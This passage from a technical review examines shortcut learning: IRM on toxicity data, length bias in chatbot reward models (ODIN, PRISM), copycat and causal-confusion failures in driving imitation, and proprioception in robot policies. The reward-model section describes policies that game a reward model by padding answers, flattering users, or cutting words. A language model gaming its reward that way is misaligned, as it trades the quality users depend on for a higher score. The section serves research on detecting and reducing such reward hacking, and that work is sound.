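In a further experiment, the models received an explicit flag showing whether a comment mentioned the identity. Comparing the results with and without the flag shows what removal and the penalty each contributed on the same data. The table gives test accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the four identities.

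| Method | With identity flag | Flag withheld |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.8 | 53.9 |
| IRM | 56.7 | 59.5 |

Withholding the flag raised ERM's accuracy by 12 points, and adding the penalty while keeping the flag raised it by 15. Doing both worked best, because the identity can still be inferred from the text without the flag, and the penalty can act on that remaining information. The comparison probably overstates the penalty's benefit, since the experimenters chose the settings partly by accuracy on the test environment.

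They suspected that the stable feature IRM had found was the length of the comment. To check, they represented each word as a list of numbers and either added or averaged the lists for each comment. Adding gives longer comments larger totals, while averaging removes most of the information about length. With sums, IRM scored 62.3 per cent in the test and ERM 56.5. With averages, IRM fell to exactly 50 per cent in both training and test, and ERM fell to 12 per cent in the test, close to the score of a model that follows identity alone.

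The researchers conclude that length was the invariant feature. This is plausible, but averaging also shrinks the word features relative to the identity flag, which these models also received. In a 50-word comment, the averages are 50 times smaller than the sums, while the flag keeps its size. A model trained with a penalty on large weights could then use the flag much more easily than the words. IRM also scored exactly 50 per cent in every test run, which looks like a collapse to a constant answer. Rescaling the averages to the typical size of the sums would have separated the effect of length from the effect of scale.

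If the conclusion is right, IRM met its objective, since the experimenters varied only the link between identity and toxicity. But length doesn't make a comment toxic, and the link between length and toxicity may not hold on a site such as Twitter, which limits the length of posts.

### Length in reward models

Length causes a similar problem in the training of chatbots. A reward model scores answers, and developers train a language model, the policy, to produce answers that score highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to a prompt $x$ in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The usual Bradley-Terry model sets the probability of that preference to

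$$\sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. If people tend to prefer longer answers in the training data, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the policy then learns to pad its answers. A designer can't withhold the length, because any model that reads the whole answer can infer how long it is.

*ODIN* (2024) instead removes the spurious feature, length, at the output. Its reward model has two heads, final layers that each produce a score from the same internal representation. The training loss steers the length-related part of the preference into one head and the rest into the other. The developers discard the length head before training the policy. In the paper's experiments with two reinforcement learning algorithms, this gave better trade-offs between answer quality and length than earlier results with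 larger tuning budgets.

Discarding the length head guarantees only that its score cannot reach the policy. The quality head still reads the complete answer, and only the training loss has discouraged it from using length. ODIN therefore combines the two remedies, since it removes a component but the removal is useful only if training has separated length from quality.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, use penalties throughout. Their method, PRISM, measures several possible shortcuts in every answer, including its length, its variety of words and a rating by GPT-4o of how much it flatters the user. The training loss is

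$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum \log \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - \lambda_1 K\bigr) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \operatorname{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2.$$

$K$ is a similarity score that is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ greatly. Subtracting it raises the margin required for pairs with similar features, where the shortcut cannot explain the preference. The effect is modest because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. When the model currently scores two answers equally, the gradient that separates them grows by at most 5 per cent. The last term penalises correlation between the reward and each shortcut feature $\Phi_j$ within a batch of answers.

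PRISM scored 87.8 per cent on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The best competing method against reward hacking scored 87.0 per cent, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size averaged 84.7 per cent across the categories. Most of PRISM's gain over the ordinary model came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4 to 93.1 per cent.

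RM-Bench tests shortcuts more directly because it varies the style of the answers. PRISM had the highest average, at 71.0 per cent against 70.1 for the next model. On the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, it scored 46.9 per cent, which is below chance. Five of the twelve other models did better, the best scoring 53.0 per cent. These models used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but style still misled the PRISM reward model.

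Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on RM-Bench, while the ordinary model's rewards correlated strongly with length. Zero correlation is not the same as ignoring length, however. Suppose that true quality $q$ and length $\ell$ both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, because thorough answers tend to be longer. Among rewards that combine the two linearly, the one that has no correlation with length is proportional to

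$$q - 0.5\,\ell.$$

This reward falls when an answer gets longer at the same quality, so a policy could raise its score by cutting words. The reward $q$ would ignore length at any given quality, but the penalty would still penalize $q$ for correlating with length. The same concern applies more strongly to creativity and helpfulness, two other features that PRISM measures, which many users would consider part of quality.

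Ye and colleagues compared ODIN and PRISM by using each to train policies from the same 9-billion-parameter model and preference data. PRISM's policies won more often against GPT-4 and gave answers of moderate length. The result favours PRISM as a whole, but it doesn't show that penalising a shortcut works better than splitting it off, because PRISM targets several shortcuts and ODIN targets only length. One of the two tests also optimised only weakly against the reward model, since it only selected the highest-reward answer from eight that the policy generated. Prolonged reinforcement learning gives a policy many more chances to exploit any remaining reliance on length.

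## Imitation learning and driving: removing the record of past motion

An engineer can easily remove the record of a car's past motion from a driving policy's input, unlike the length of an answer, because the record usually arrives as separate numbers or images. Deciding whether to remove it is harder, because past motion can mislead the policy but also provides information it needs, such as the car's speed.

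Many driving policies come from behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict an expert's recorded actions from what the expert observed. An open-loop test scores the network's predictions against further recordings. In a closed-loop test, the network controls the car, so its actions determine its next inputs. Most of the problems with using past motion as an input appear only in the closed-loop test.

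### Why copying the last action scores well

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two networks trained to drive from the same recordings. The first gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the second gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and when it drives, the light stays off until something else makes the car brake. This kind of failure is called causal confusion: a cloned policy treats something that accompanies the expert's actions as their cause.

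A policy that sees past images can work out the last action from how the view changed, even without a brake light. It can then learn to repeat that action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a recording of 300 frames shows a car waiting at a red light and driving off when it turns green. The expert switches from brake to throttle once, so a policy that repeats the expert's last action is wrong on only one frame. When that policy drives, it repeats its own last action instead, so it keeps braking after the light turns green. Wen and colleagues expect the problem wherever successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations.

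A small linear example shows why training does so little to discourage copying. Let the right action $x_t$ have mean zero and variance 1, and let it drift slowly whatever the policy does:

$$x_t = 0.99\,x_{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

The camera measures $x_t$ with error variance 0.1. The previous action is the expert's, $x_{t-1}$, in the recordings, but the policy's previous output on the road. The table gives mean squared errors.

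| Rule | On recorded data | When driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 × previous action | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| Camera reading only | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Best linear rule on both | 0.017 | 0.052 |

Once a network copies past actions, learning to use the camera as well lowers its error on recorded data by only 0.003. On the road, the same change lowers the error from 1 to 0.052. A network that stops learning slightly too early can therefore look almost perfect on recorded data and still be unable to drive. In the last row, the best rule using both inputs drives better than the camera alone, so past actions are not harmful in themselves.

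De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang, Devin and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two networks that were identical except that only one received the car's past positions. The network with the history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99, but it drove worse, with a distance score of 145 against 269 and an average of 6.5 collisions against 3.4.

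### Letting trials choose the mask

To study causal confusion in a controlled setting, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of standard tasks. In MountainCar, where a car must rock its way up a hill, and Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, they added it as an extra number. In three Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a symbol. Policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's held-out actions better but scored fewer points.

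A designer who does not know which input to mask has to choose among $2^n$ masks for $n$ inputs, and predictive accuracy on the demonstrations is a poor guide because it favours keeping the misleading input. The paper's solution is to train one network that can act under any mask. In each training step, it draws a random mask $G$, a list of zeros and ones, and the network computes

$$\pi_G(x) = f(x \odot G,\; G),$$

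where $\odot$ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask. The network also receives $G$ itself, so it can tell a missing input from one whose value is zero.

Next, the algorithm tries out masks. In the version that uses rewards, the policy acts for an episode under one mask, and the algorithm records the total reward. A linear regression then estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and the algorithm draws later masks that favour the inputs with high estimates. At the end, it keeps the inputs whose estimated contribution is positive. The regression has only $n$ weights to fit, so the algorithm does not need to try every mask. However, this method assumes that contributions roughly add up, which could fail for inputs that are useful only together.

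The other version collects situations in which the masked policies disagree most, asks the expert which action to take in each, and favours the masks whose policies agree with the expert.

When it used rewards, the search found the correct mask in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of episodes and came close to the performance of policies without the extra input. GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Querying the expert also identified the correct mask in both tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels situations the learner reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to earn similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

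For the Atari games, a separate network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, ideally representing the planted symbol and the game objects with different numbers. This compression reduced performance somewhat. When the search used rewards, it matched the policy trained without the symbol on Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confused policy in Enduro. Querying the expert did not help in these games, probably because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward.

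De Haan and colleagues tested whether the method needs separate inputs by rotating MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed the previous action with the physical state. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when the search used rewards, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries. They validated the method only in these fairly simple settings. On a real road, using the version that relies on rewards would require letting badly masked policies drive.

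### Adversarial training against copying

Wen and colleagues assume that the designer knows the misleading variable, the previous action, but cannot delete it because it is implicit in the history. They found clear signs of copying in six robot tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In all six, a small network given the nine preceding actions predicted a cloned policy's next action more accurately than the expert's. In Hopper, its error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. One cloned walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

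Their method splits the policy into an encoder $E$, which turns the history into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which turns the features into an action. An adversary $D$ tries to guess the previous action $a_{t-1}$. The encoder trains to predict the current action $a_t$ and to make the adversary fail. Leaving out a further term that limits how much information the features carry, the objective is

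$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\ell(F(e_t), a_t) - \alpha\,\ell(D(e_t, a_t), a_{t-1})\,\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $\alpha$ sets the adversary's weight.

The adversary receives the current action $a_t$ as well as the features. Without $a_t$, the penalty could also remove information the policy needs, because if successive actions have a correlation of 0.99, features that reveal nothing about the last action can reveal almost nothing about the current one. When the adversary has $a_t$ as an input, information that $a_t$ shares with $a_{t-1}$ doesn't improve its prediction, so the penalty applies only to what the features reveal about $a_{t-1}$ beyond what $a_t$ already does.

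The policies received joint positions but not velocities, so a single frame did not show how fast the joints were moving. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

| Task | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with adversary | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
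| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

Removing the earlier frame prevents copying, but in five of the six tasks it did more harm than copying did. The adversary let the policy keep the velocity information while copying less. In Hopper, a network given the current action and the adversarially trained features predicted the previous action no better than one given the current action alone. With ordinary features, the error was about a thirteenth as large.

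The Hopper results also show that choosing between policies by their prediction error on recorded data can mislead. Adding the adversary, without the extra information limit, raised the error in predicting the expert's held-out actions from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but it raised the reward from 293 to 683.

The method has done less well with images. Wen and colleagues describe the improvement there as not yet significant. In a later paper by two of the same researchers and others, the method mostly did worse than ordinary training on image histories.

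### A network designed to predict changes

That later work, *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), tries to solve the problem through the network's design. One stream receives the current image and six earlier ones, and is trained only to predict the change in the expert's action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. A second stream receives the current image and the first stream's internal features, and chooses the action. Training does not use the second stream's errors to update the first, so reducing the imitation loss cannot push the first stream back to copying the previous action.

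The reasoning is that the change in action is close to zero both for a car that keeps braking and for one that keeps accelerating. The output of a stream that predicts changes should therefore depend little on which of the two is happening, and mainly on events that call for a new action, such as a pedestrian stepping out.

Chuang and colleagues present this as a network that avoids copying by design, but the guarantee is weaker than that of a mask. The past images still enter the network, and the paper acknowledges that its objective cannot ensure that all information about the last action disappears. In the linear example, it wouldn't disappear at all. The best prediction of the change is

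$$0.166\,y_t - 0.174\,a_{t-1},$$

where $y_t$ is the camera reading. The second stream also has $y_t$, so it could subtract the first term, recover $a_{t-1}$ exactly and copy as before.

The design helped considerably when Chuang and colleagues tested it in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. The table gives the number of routes completed in dense traffic without a collision or a timeout, averaged over three trained policies.

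| Method | Training town and weather | New weather | New town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Image history | 34.1 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| Image history with adversary | 31.2 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Change-predicting stream | 52.0 | 19.0 | 25.7 |

In many of the ordinary history policy's failures, the car stopped for an obstacle and never restarted. To measure copying directly, the experimenters took moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep driving, then replaced every past image with the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The ordinary policy switched to stopping in 40.9 per cent of these cases, and the new one in 16.2 per cent.

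An ablation in the same paper makes it unclear how much of the gain comes from removing the past action. When the first stream was trained to predict $a_{t-1}$, the information the design is meant to exclude, the policy still completed 47.0 routes. It kept 13 of the 18 routes gained over the ordinary history policy, and the remaining difference is about the size of the variation between runs. Separating the two streams may therefore matter more than what the first one predicts, perhaps because it forces the second to learn from the current image.

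The comparison with a single image depends on what else the policy receives. Chuang and colleagues withheld the speedometer reading from all methods. A policy with seven images loses little, because it can infer its speed from how the scene shifts between them. A policy with one image loses information about its own speed and the motion of every other vehicle. Its 13.1 completed routes therefore result from removing far more than the last action.

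### The nuPlan ablation

A planner that receives the positions of surrounding objects instead of raw images allows a cleaner test, because an engineer can remove the car's own past motion and keep that of other road users. Cheng, Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), using nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of driving in four cities with a simulator for closed-loop tests. Their planner receives a map, the route, the traffic lights and up to two seconds of other road users' movement. It outputs a path for the car to follow over the next eight seconds, which a conventional controller turns into steering and acceleration.

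The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's. The closed-loop scores, also out of 100, combine obedience to traffic rules, progress, comfort and other criteria over 15 seconds of simulated driving. Other vehicles replay their recorded movements in the non-reactive version and respond to the car in the reactive version. The two test sets have 280 scenes each, one drawn at random and the other made up of scenes in which a strong rule-based planner did badly.

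The first two rows below differ only in whether the network uses the same encoder for its own history as for other vehicles' histories. The next four have no history, and each adds one input to the row above. In the last two rows, training randomly withholds some of the inputs.

| Inputs about the car itself | Random: open-loop | Random: non-reactive | Random: reactive | Hard: open-loop | Hard: non-reactive | Hard: reactive |
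|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, shared encoder | 90.2 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 88.3 | 48.6 | 51.3 |
| History, separate encoder | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| Position and heading | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 | 71.4 | 68.4 | 63.1 |
| + velocity | 86.4 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 82.3 | 68.2 | 62.5 |
| + acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 54.9 |
| + steering angle | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 65.2 | 56.0 |
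| Up to acceleration, with dropout | 88.8 | 86.7 | 75.8 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| Up to steering, with dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 72.7 | 61.7 |

On the random scenes, removing everything except position and heading raised the non-reactive score by at least 25 points but lowered the open-loop score by about nine, so an engineer who relied on recorded data would have kept the history.

The car's current state was also a source of shortcuts. Adding current velocity to the inputs lowered the non-reactive score by almost five points, even though velocity is clearly useful for planning. In one left turn, Cheng and colleagues changed the steering input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians without changing the scene, and the planner with all the inputs planned a path off the road. It had apparently learned to extend the current steering angle instead of following the lane.

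They nevertheless call the model with only position and heading "fundamentally ambiguous". Suppose two cars are at the same spot, one moving at 5 metres per second and the other at 15. The model receives identical inputs for both. If each car keeps its speed, they will be 40 and 120 metres further on after eight seconds, so a plan of 80 metres, the average, is wrong by 40 metres for either car. This ambiguity explains the low open-loop score. It may matter less in the simulator because the model can infer a sensible speed from the traffic and the road, and because the controller that follows the path still has access to the car's actual motion. In CARLA, by contrast, the network had to set the throttle.

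To keep the useful part of this information, the researchers used dropout. During training, the planner always receives the position and heading, but each other input about the car's own motion is dropped with a set probability. At their preferred rate of 75 per cent, velocity, acceleration and steering are all absent in 42 per cent of training cases and all present in fewer than 2 per cent, assuming each is dropped independently. The planner therefore has to learn to plan from the scene and can use the extra inputs only to refine the plan. It receives all of these inputs when it drives.

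Dropout discourages reliance on the inputs but does not prevent it, so it provides no functional invariance. Its advantage over complete removal is mainly in the open-loop score, which rose from 81.1 to 87.1. The non-reactive score rose from 86.0 to 86.5, which is too small a change to mean much, because the paper reports the planner with all inputs and no dropout twice, and the two sets of closed-loop scores differ by up to three points. On the hard scenes, dropout scored four points higher than complete removal when other traffic replayed its recorded movements and one point lower when the traffic reacted.

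The benefit of removal also depended on how the planner was trained. In all the main comparisons, training shifted the car slightly off the expert's path and recentred the coordinates on its new position, so that the planner learned to recover from small errors. Without either step, the non-reactive score was 71.9 with position and heading and 65.8 with history, a difference of only about six points. Shifting the car without recentring raised the score with position and heading to 74.3, and doing both raised it to 86.0. The history model gained nothing from similar training. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it was extrapolating from the car's past motion, in which case practice at recovering would teach it little about the road.

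Removal alone therefore accounts for a modest part of the 25 points. The rest required both removal and recovery training together.

### A planner that could not turn without history

A test on a real car gives a reason for caution. Sun, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving*, trained a planner on ten hours of human driving and installed it in a production car. They varied two of the planner's inputs, the car's own history and its target speed for three seconds later.

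With history and a target speed, the planner passed 80 per cent of straight scenes and 75 per cent of turns. Without history, it passed 65 per cent of straight scenes and no turns. With history but no target speed, it passed no scenes, so history alone was not enough.

The paper does not establish why the turns failed. The planner may have needed its recent motion to tell how far into a turn it was and how sharply it was already steering. In nuPlan, the map and route supply this information more directly, but Sun and colleagues' system works without a detailed map. The number of test scenes is also unclear. The paper concludes from its open-loop results that history improves the match with human driving, which is puzzling because the version without history had the smallest average deviation, 0.34 metres against 0.63 for the version with history and a target speed.

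The two results suggest that an engineer should remove history only after checking that the remaining inputs still determine what the policy should do. They nearly did in nuPlan, but apparently did not in this car, at least during turns.

### Tests that reward the shortcut

Much research on driving from camera images has relied on open-loop tests with nuScenes, a collection of recorded city driving. In these tests, information about the car's own motion can almost replace the camera images. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compares UniAD and VAD, two planners that process camera images in several stages, with a small network trained to plan from only the car's velocity, acceleration, heading angle and a command such as "turn left".

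The table gives the average distance from the human driver's path, the percentage of planned paths that hit another object, and the percentage that cross the edge of the road.

| Planner | Where own motion enters | Distance (m) | Collisions | Road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Nowhere | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| UniAD | Perception stage | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.72 |
| UniAD | Perception and planning | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
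| VAD | Nowhere | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD | Perception stage | 0.72 | 0.54 | 2.72 |
| VAD | Perception and planning | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Small network without cameras | Its main input | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight on at current speed | Its only input | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

The blind network matches the full planners on the two usual measures, distance and collisions, probably because 73.9 per cent of the data show a car driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually correct. The researchers introduced a road-edge measure that reveals some of what the blind network misses.

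When the researchers gave VAD blank images, its ability to detect objects fell to zero, but its average distance from the human path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed input while leaving the images intact raised that distance to 3.19 metres. When they set the speed to 100 metres per second, VAD planned an unreasonably long path, although the images showed an ordinary street.

In the middle rows for each planner, the planning stage does not receive the car's motion, but the perception stage still uses it to line up successive images. Using it there was enough to cut VAD's error from 1.25 to 0.72 metres. A planner can therefore depend on the car's motion even when it appears to have no access to it.

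Open-loop scores on nuScenes are not enough to determine whether removing the car's past motion from their input would make these planners safer. None of the planners drove in the experiment, and a policy that ignores the road can get nearly the best score. Li and colleagues therefore ask for more varied data and measures instead of further competition on the existing ones.

### Using the expert's gaze as a penalty

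Where a misleading feature is part of the image, information about what the expert looked at can take the place of a mask. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's eye movements as they played Atari games and drove in CARLA. The method turns the gaze into a map $g$ that is bright around the points where the person looked, including shortly before and after each frame. It then trains the policy with the loss

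$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \lambda\,\lVert \phi(\psi(o)) - g \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$ is the usual imitation loss, $\psi(o)$ holds the network's internal features for the image $o$, and $\phi$ converts them into a map of where the network is most active. The second term, averaged over images and pixels, rewards activity where the expert looked. The policy needs no gaze data when it acts.

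The paper proves that such a policy ignores misleading features if the expert's gaze does not depend on those features and all the network's features can be recovered from the gaze map. The second condition makes the proof easy, because the action is then a function of the gaze alone. It is also undesirable, because knowing where a driver looked is not enough to drive. For example, a traffic light can attract the same gaze when it is red and when it is green. The paper therefore uses a version of $\phi$ that does not meet the second condition, so the guarantee does not cover the policies it trains.

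Across 15 Atari games, the gaze penalty raised scores over behavioural cloning by 13.0 per cent on average. When the experimenters printed the previous action on the screen, as in the earlier causal confusion experiments, the gain was 27.1 per cent. The best of the other gaze penalties gained 5.2 per cent without the printed action and 12.8 per cent with it. In CARLA, the gaze penalty improved the driving score by 8.2 per cent on routes from the demonstrations and 8.5 per cent on unseen routes.

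The paper does not compare the gaze penalty with removal, but these results allow that comparison, because ordinary cloning on the unaltered games corresponds to removing the printed action. Cloning on the unaltered games scored higher than the gaze penalty on the altered games in 11 of the 15. In Qbert, for example, cloning scored 8,646 without the printed action and 3,597 with it, and the gaze penalty raised the lower score to 5,840. Deleting the misleading feature usually works better when an engineer can do it, but the penalty can help when nobody knows what to delete.

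Gaze shows where to look but not which moment matters, so it cannot distinguish a useful past frame from one that leads the policy to copy the previous action. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design the method for the copycat problem.

### An IRM penalty in imitation learning

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, applied the IRMv1 penalty to two related imitation methods, GAIL and AIRL. Both reward a policy when a second network, the discriminator, classifies its behaviour as the expert's. If the discriminator relies on an accidental feature of the expert's behaviour, the policy learns to reproduce that feature instead of the skill. They therefore added the penalty to the discriminator's loss.

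The experiments tested the penalty on four simulated robots, with two ways of training the policy. Average reward was higher with the penalty in all 16 comparisons. With GAIL and one of the training methods, the reward on the Ant robot rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but their consistency is encouraging.

It is less clear that the penalty worked by removing spurious features. The robots had no planted shortcut, and the tests did not change the environment. The penalty may have helped by restraining the discriminator, since an overconfident discriminator gives the policy a poor training signal and almost any restraint on it can help. A penalty unrelated to environments did better than IRM in one of the 16 comparisons and better than no penalty in several others.

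The paper's small navigation task comes closer to testing invariance, because the experts reached the target through different intermediate points. The penalised version beat the unpenalised one in 16 of 32 cases (four penalty weights in each of eight settings), which doesn't support the consistent benefit that Ovinnikov and Buhmann report. The best weight varied between settings, and in one setting the unpenalised version did best.

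The paper also argues that the method needs no environment labels if the data come from several experts or from successive versions of the policy. But pooling such data discards the differences that IRM relies on, as Lin and colleagues' proof about unlabelled environments shows. The paper's results are better evidence for regularising a discriminator than for using IRM to fix causal confusion.

### Driving systems in 2026

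*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes shortcut learning as an open challenge for planners that turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Some recent planners use vision-language models, which process images and text together, and do better in closed-loop tests. The paper warns that standard driving measures cannot show whether the improvement comes from a better grasp of causes or from new shortcuts in the language.

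*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) argues that the criterion for which inputs count as causes should not depend on the training data. It notes that current remedies, including Cheng and colleagues' dropout, require engineers to retrain the planner and identify the misleading inputs from learned features or a list fixed in advance. The paper instead uses physics to audit existing planners.

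*Beyond Planning* (2026), which trains a planner and a vehicle controller together, makes a more targeted removal by withholding the car's acceleration from the controller. When the controller received this input, it could infer its previous command and repeat it. The fault appeared after upshifts, which briefly interrupt the engine's pull and reduce acceleration. The controller inferred from the low acceleration that its previous command had been low, so it issued another low command and stayed at that level.

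The designers removed acceleration but kept the car's forward speed and turning rate. They calculated the turning rate from only the present and past headings. The usual central difference compares the heading one step later with the heading one step earlier, so in recorded data it would reveal part of the expert's next movement.

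## Robot manipulation: removing the robot's own position readings

A robot that handles objects usually receives camera images and readings of its own joint angles, its hand position and how far its gripper is open. Roboticists call these readings proprioception, after the human sense of where one's limbs are. They are a short list of numbers, so an engineer can remove them as easily as the record of a car's past motion.

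A policy can use the robot's position readings to memorise trajectories. If every demonstration starts from the same pose and uses the same table, the hand's position almost determines the expert's next movement. A network can then learn which movement goes with which position and make little use of the cameras. It will fit the demonstrations well but fail when the table moves.

### A table at a new height

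In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a real robot that puts a pen into a holder. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a large pretrained robot policy, on 300 demonstrations with the tabletop always at 80 cm. They then ran 30 trials at that height and 30 at each of two new heights. The results table gives the number of successes.

| Position readings | Cameras on the wrist | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
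|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | One, normal view | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept, with noise added to the height in training | One, normal view | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Kept, with the height corrected for the table | One, normal view | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Removed | One, normal view | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Removed | Two, wide-angle | 30 | 30 | 29 |

A little algebra shows how the first policy could fail so completely. Let $T$ be the table's height in centimetres, $h$ the hand's height above the table and $h^*$ the height above the table at which it should grasp. The sensors report $s = T + h$, and the right movement is $h^* - h$. In the demonstrations, the rule $80 + h^* - s$ always gives this movement. At other table heights it gives

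$$80 + h^* - s = (h^* - h) - (T - 80).$$

With the table at 90 cm, this rule sends the hand 10 cm too low, into the table, and at 72 cm it stops the hand 8 cm above the pen.

The experimenters corrected the reading by shifting it by the change in table height. The policy then succeeded in all 60 trials at the new heights, and it did better than the policy without readings that used the same single camera. Like the angle sensor whose offset drifted with temperature, the hand's height is therefore a useful input once it is corrected, in this case by subtracting the table's height. A robot in a new kitchen would have to measure the table before making this correction.

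The noise was a random error of up to 5 cm, added to the height reading during training. This is only a partial remedy, because the reading can still influence the action. If a linear rule gives the reading a weight $w$, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds exactly $w^2\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error, which penalizes large weights. Suppose the camera can measure the hand's height above the table with a standard error of 1 cm. Noise distributed uniformly between −5 and 5 cm has a variance of 8.3 cm², which lowers the best weight on the reading from 1 to 0.11. Raising the table by 10 cm would still put the hand about 1 cm off, which could be enough to miss a pen.

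Adding this kind of noise differs from IRM because the designer has to identify the suspect reading, and the method doesn't compare environments. IRM would not have worked on these demonstrations, because they all came from one table height and so provided only one environment.

Zhao and colleagues also collected demonstrations at ten table heights from 75 to 84 cm. A policy trained on these data in the ordinary way, with the position readings and two wide-angle cameras, succeeded in 12 per cent of trials at 72 and 90 cm. With the same cameras, adding noise to the readings gave 63 per cent success and removing them gave 98 per cent. Demonstrations labelled by table height would have suited an invariance penalty, but the study did not include one.

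Removal also helped when the experimenters moved objects sideways. With the wide-angle cameras, it raised success from 0 to 58 per cent when the pen holder was shifted by 5 or 10 cm. It raised success from 18 to 83 per cent in a shirt-folding task with displaced arms, and from 12 to 78 per cent in a task where a whole-body robot fetched a bottle from a displaced refrigerator. Two other kinds of policy network showed the same pattern as $\pi_0$ on the pen task. Removal barely changed success rates in familiar conditions. Success at shirt folding fell from 100 to 97 per cent, and the average on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, rose from 93.8 to 94.5 per cent.

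The experimenters used a narrow range of training positions so that any generalisation would come from the policy and not from varied data. This makes the comparison clear, but it also makes the policy unusually likely to memorise. A company with demonstrations from hundreds of kitchens might benefit less from removing the position readings.

### What else had to change

Removing the readings was not enough by itself. The successful policies output relative hand movements, such as "2 cm down". Zhao and colleagues also trained three versions without the readings, which output absolute hand positions, absolute joint angles or changes in joint angle. All three worked at 80 cm but failed every trial at the new heights.

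When commands are absolute positions, the right command is $T + h^*$, which depends on the table's height $T$. A policy trained only at 80 cm had no chance to learn that dependence. The relative movement $h^* - h$ depends only on what a wrist camera can see.

Changes in joint angle fail because the same hand movement requires different turns from different starting positions. To lower its hand by 1 cm, a straight one-metre arm that pivots at the shoulder must turn by 0.66 degrees if the hand is 50 cm above the shoulder, and by 0.72 degrees if it is 60 cm above. The wrist camera may show the same picture in both cases, so a policy without joint readings can't determine which turn to make. In an arm with six or seven joints, the wrong turns would also tilt the hand and push it sideways.

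The cameras also had to show everything the task required. The next table gives success rates, in per cent, for policies without readings.

| Cameras | New table heights | Pen holder moved |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead only | 22 | 13 |
| Overhead and one normal wrist camera | 87 | 27 |
| Overhead and two normal wrist cameras | 92 | 40 |
| Overhead and one wide-angle wrist camera | 92 | 50 |
| Overhead and two wide-angle wrist cameras | 98 | 58 |
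| Two wide-angle wrist cameras only | 100 | 100 |

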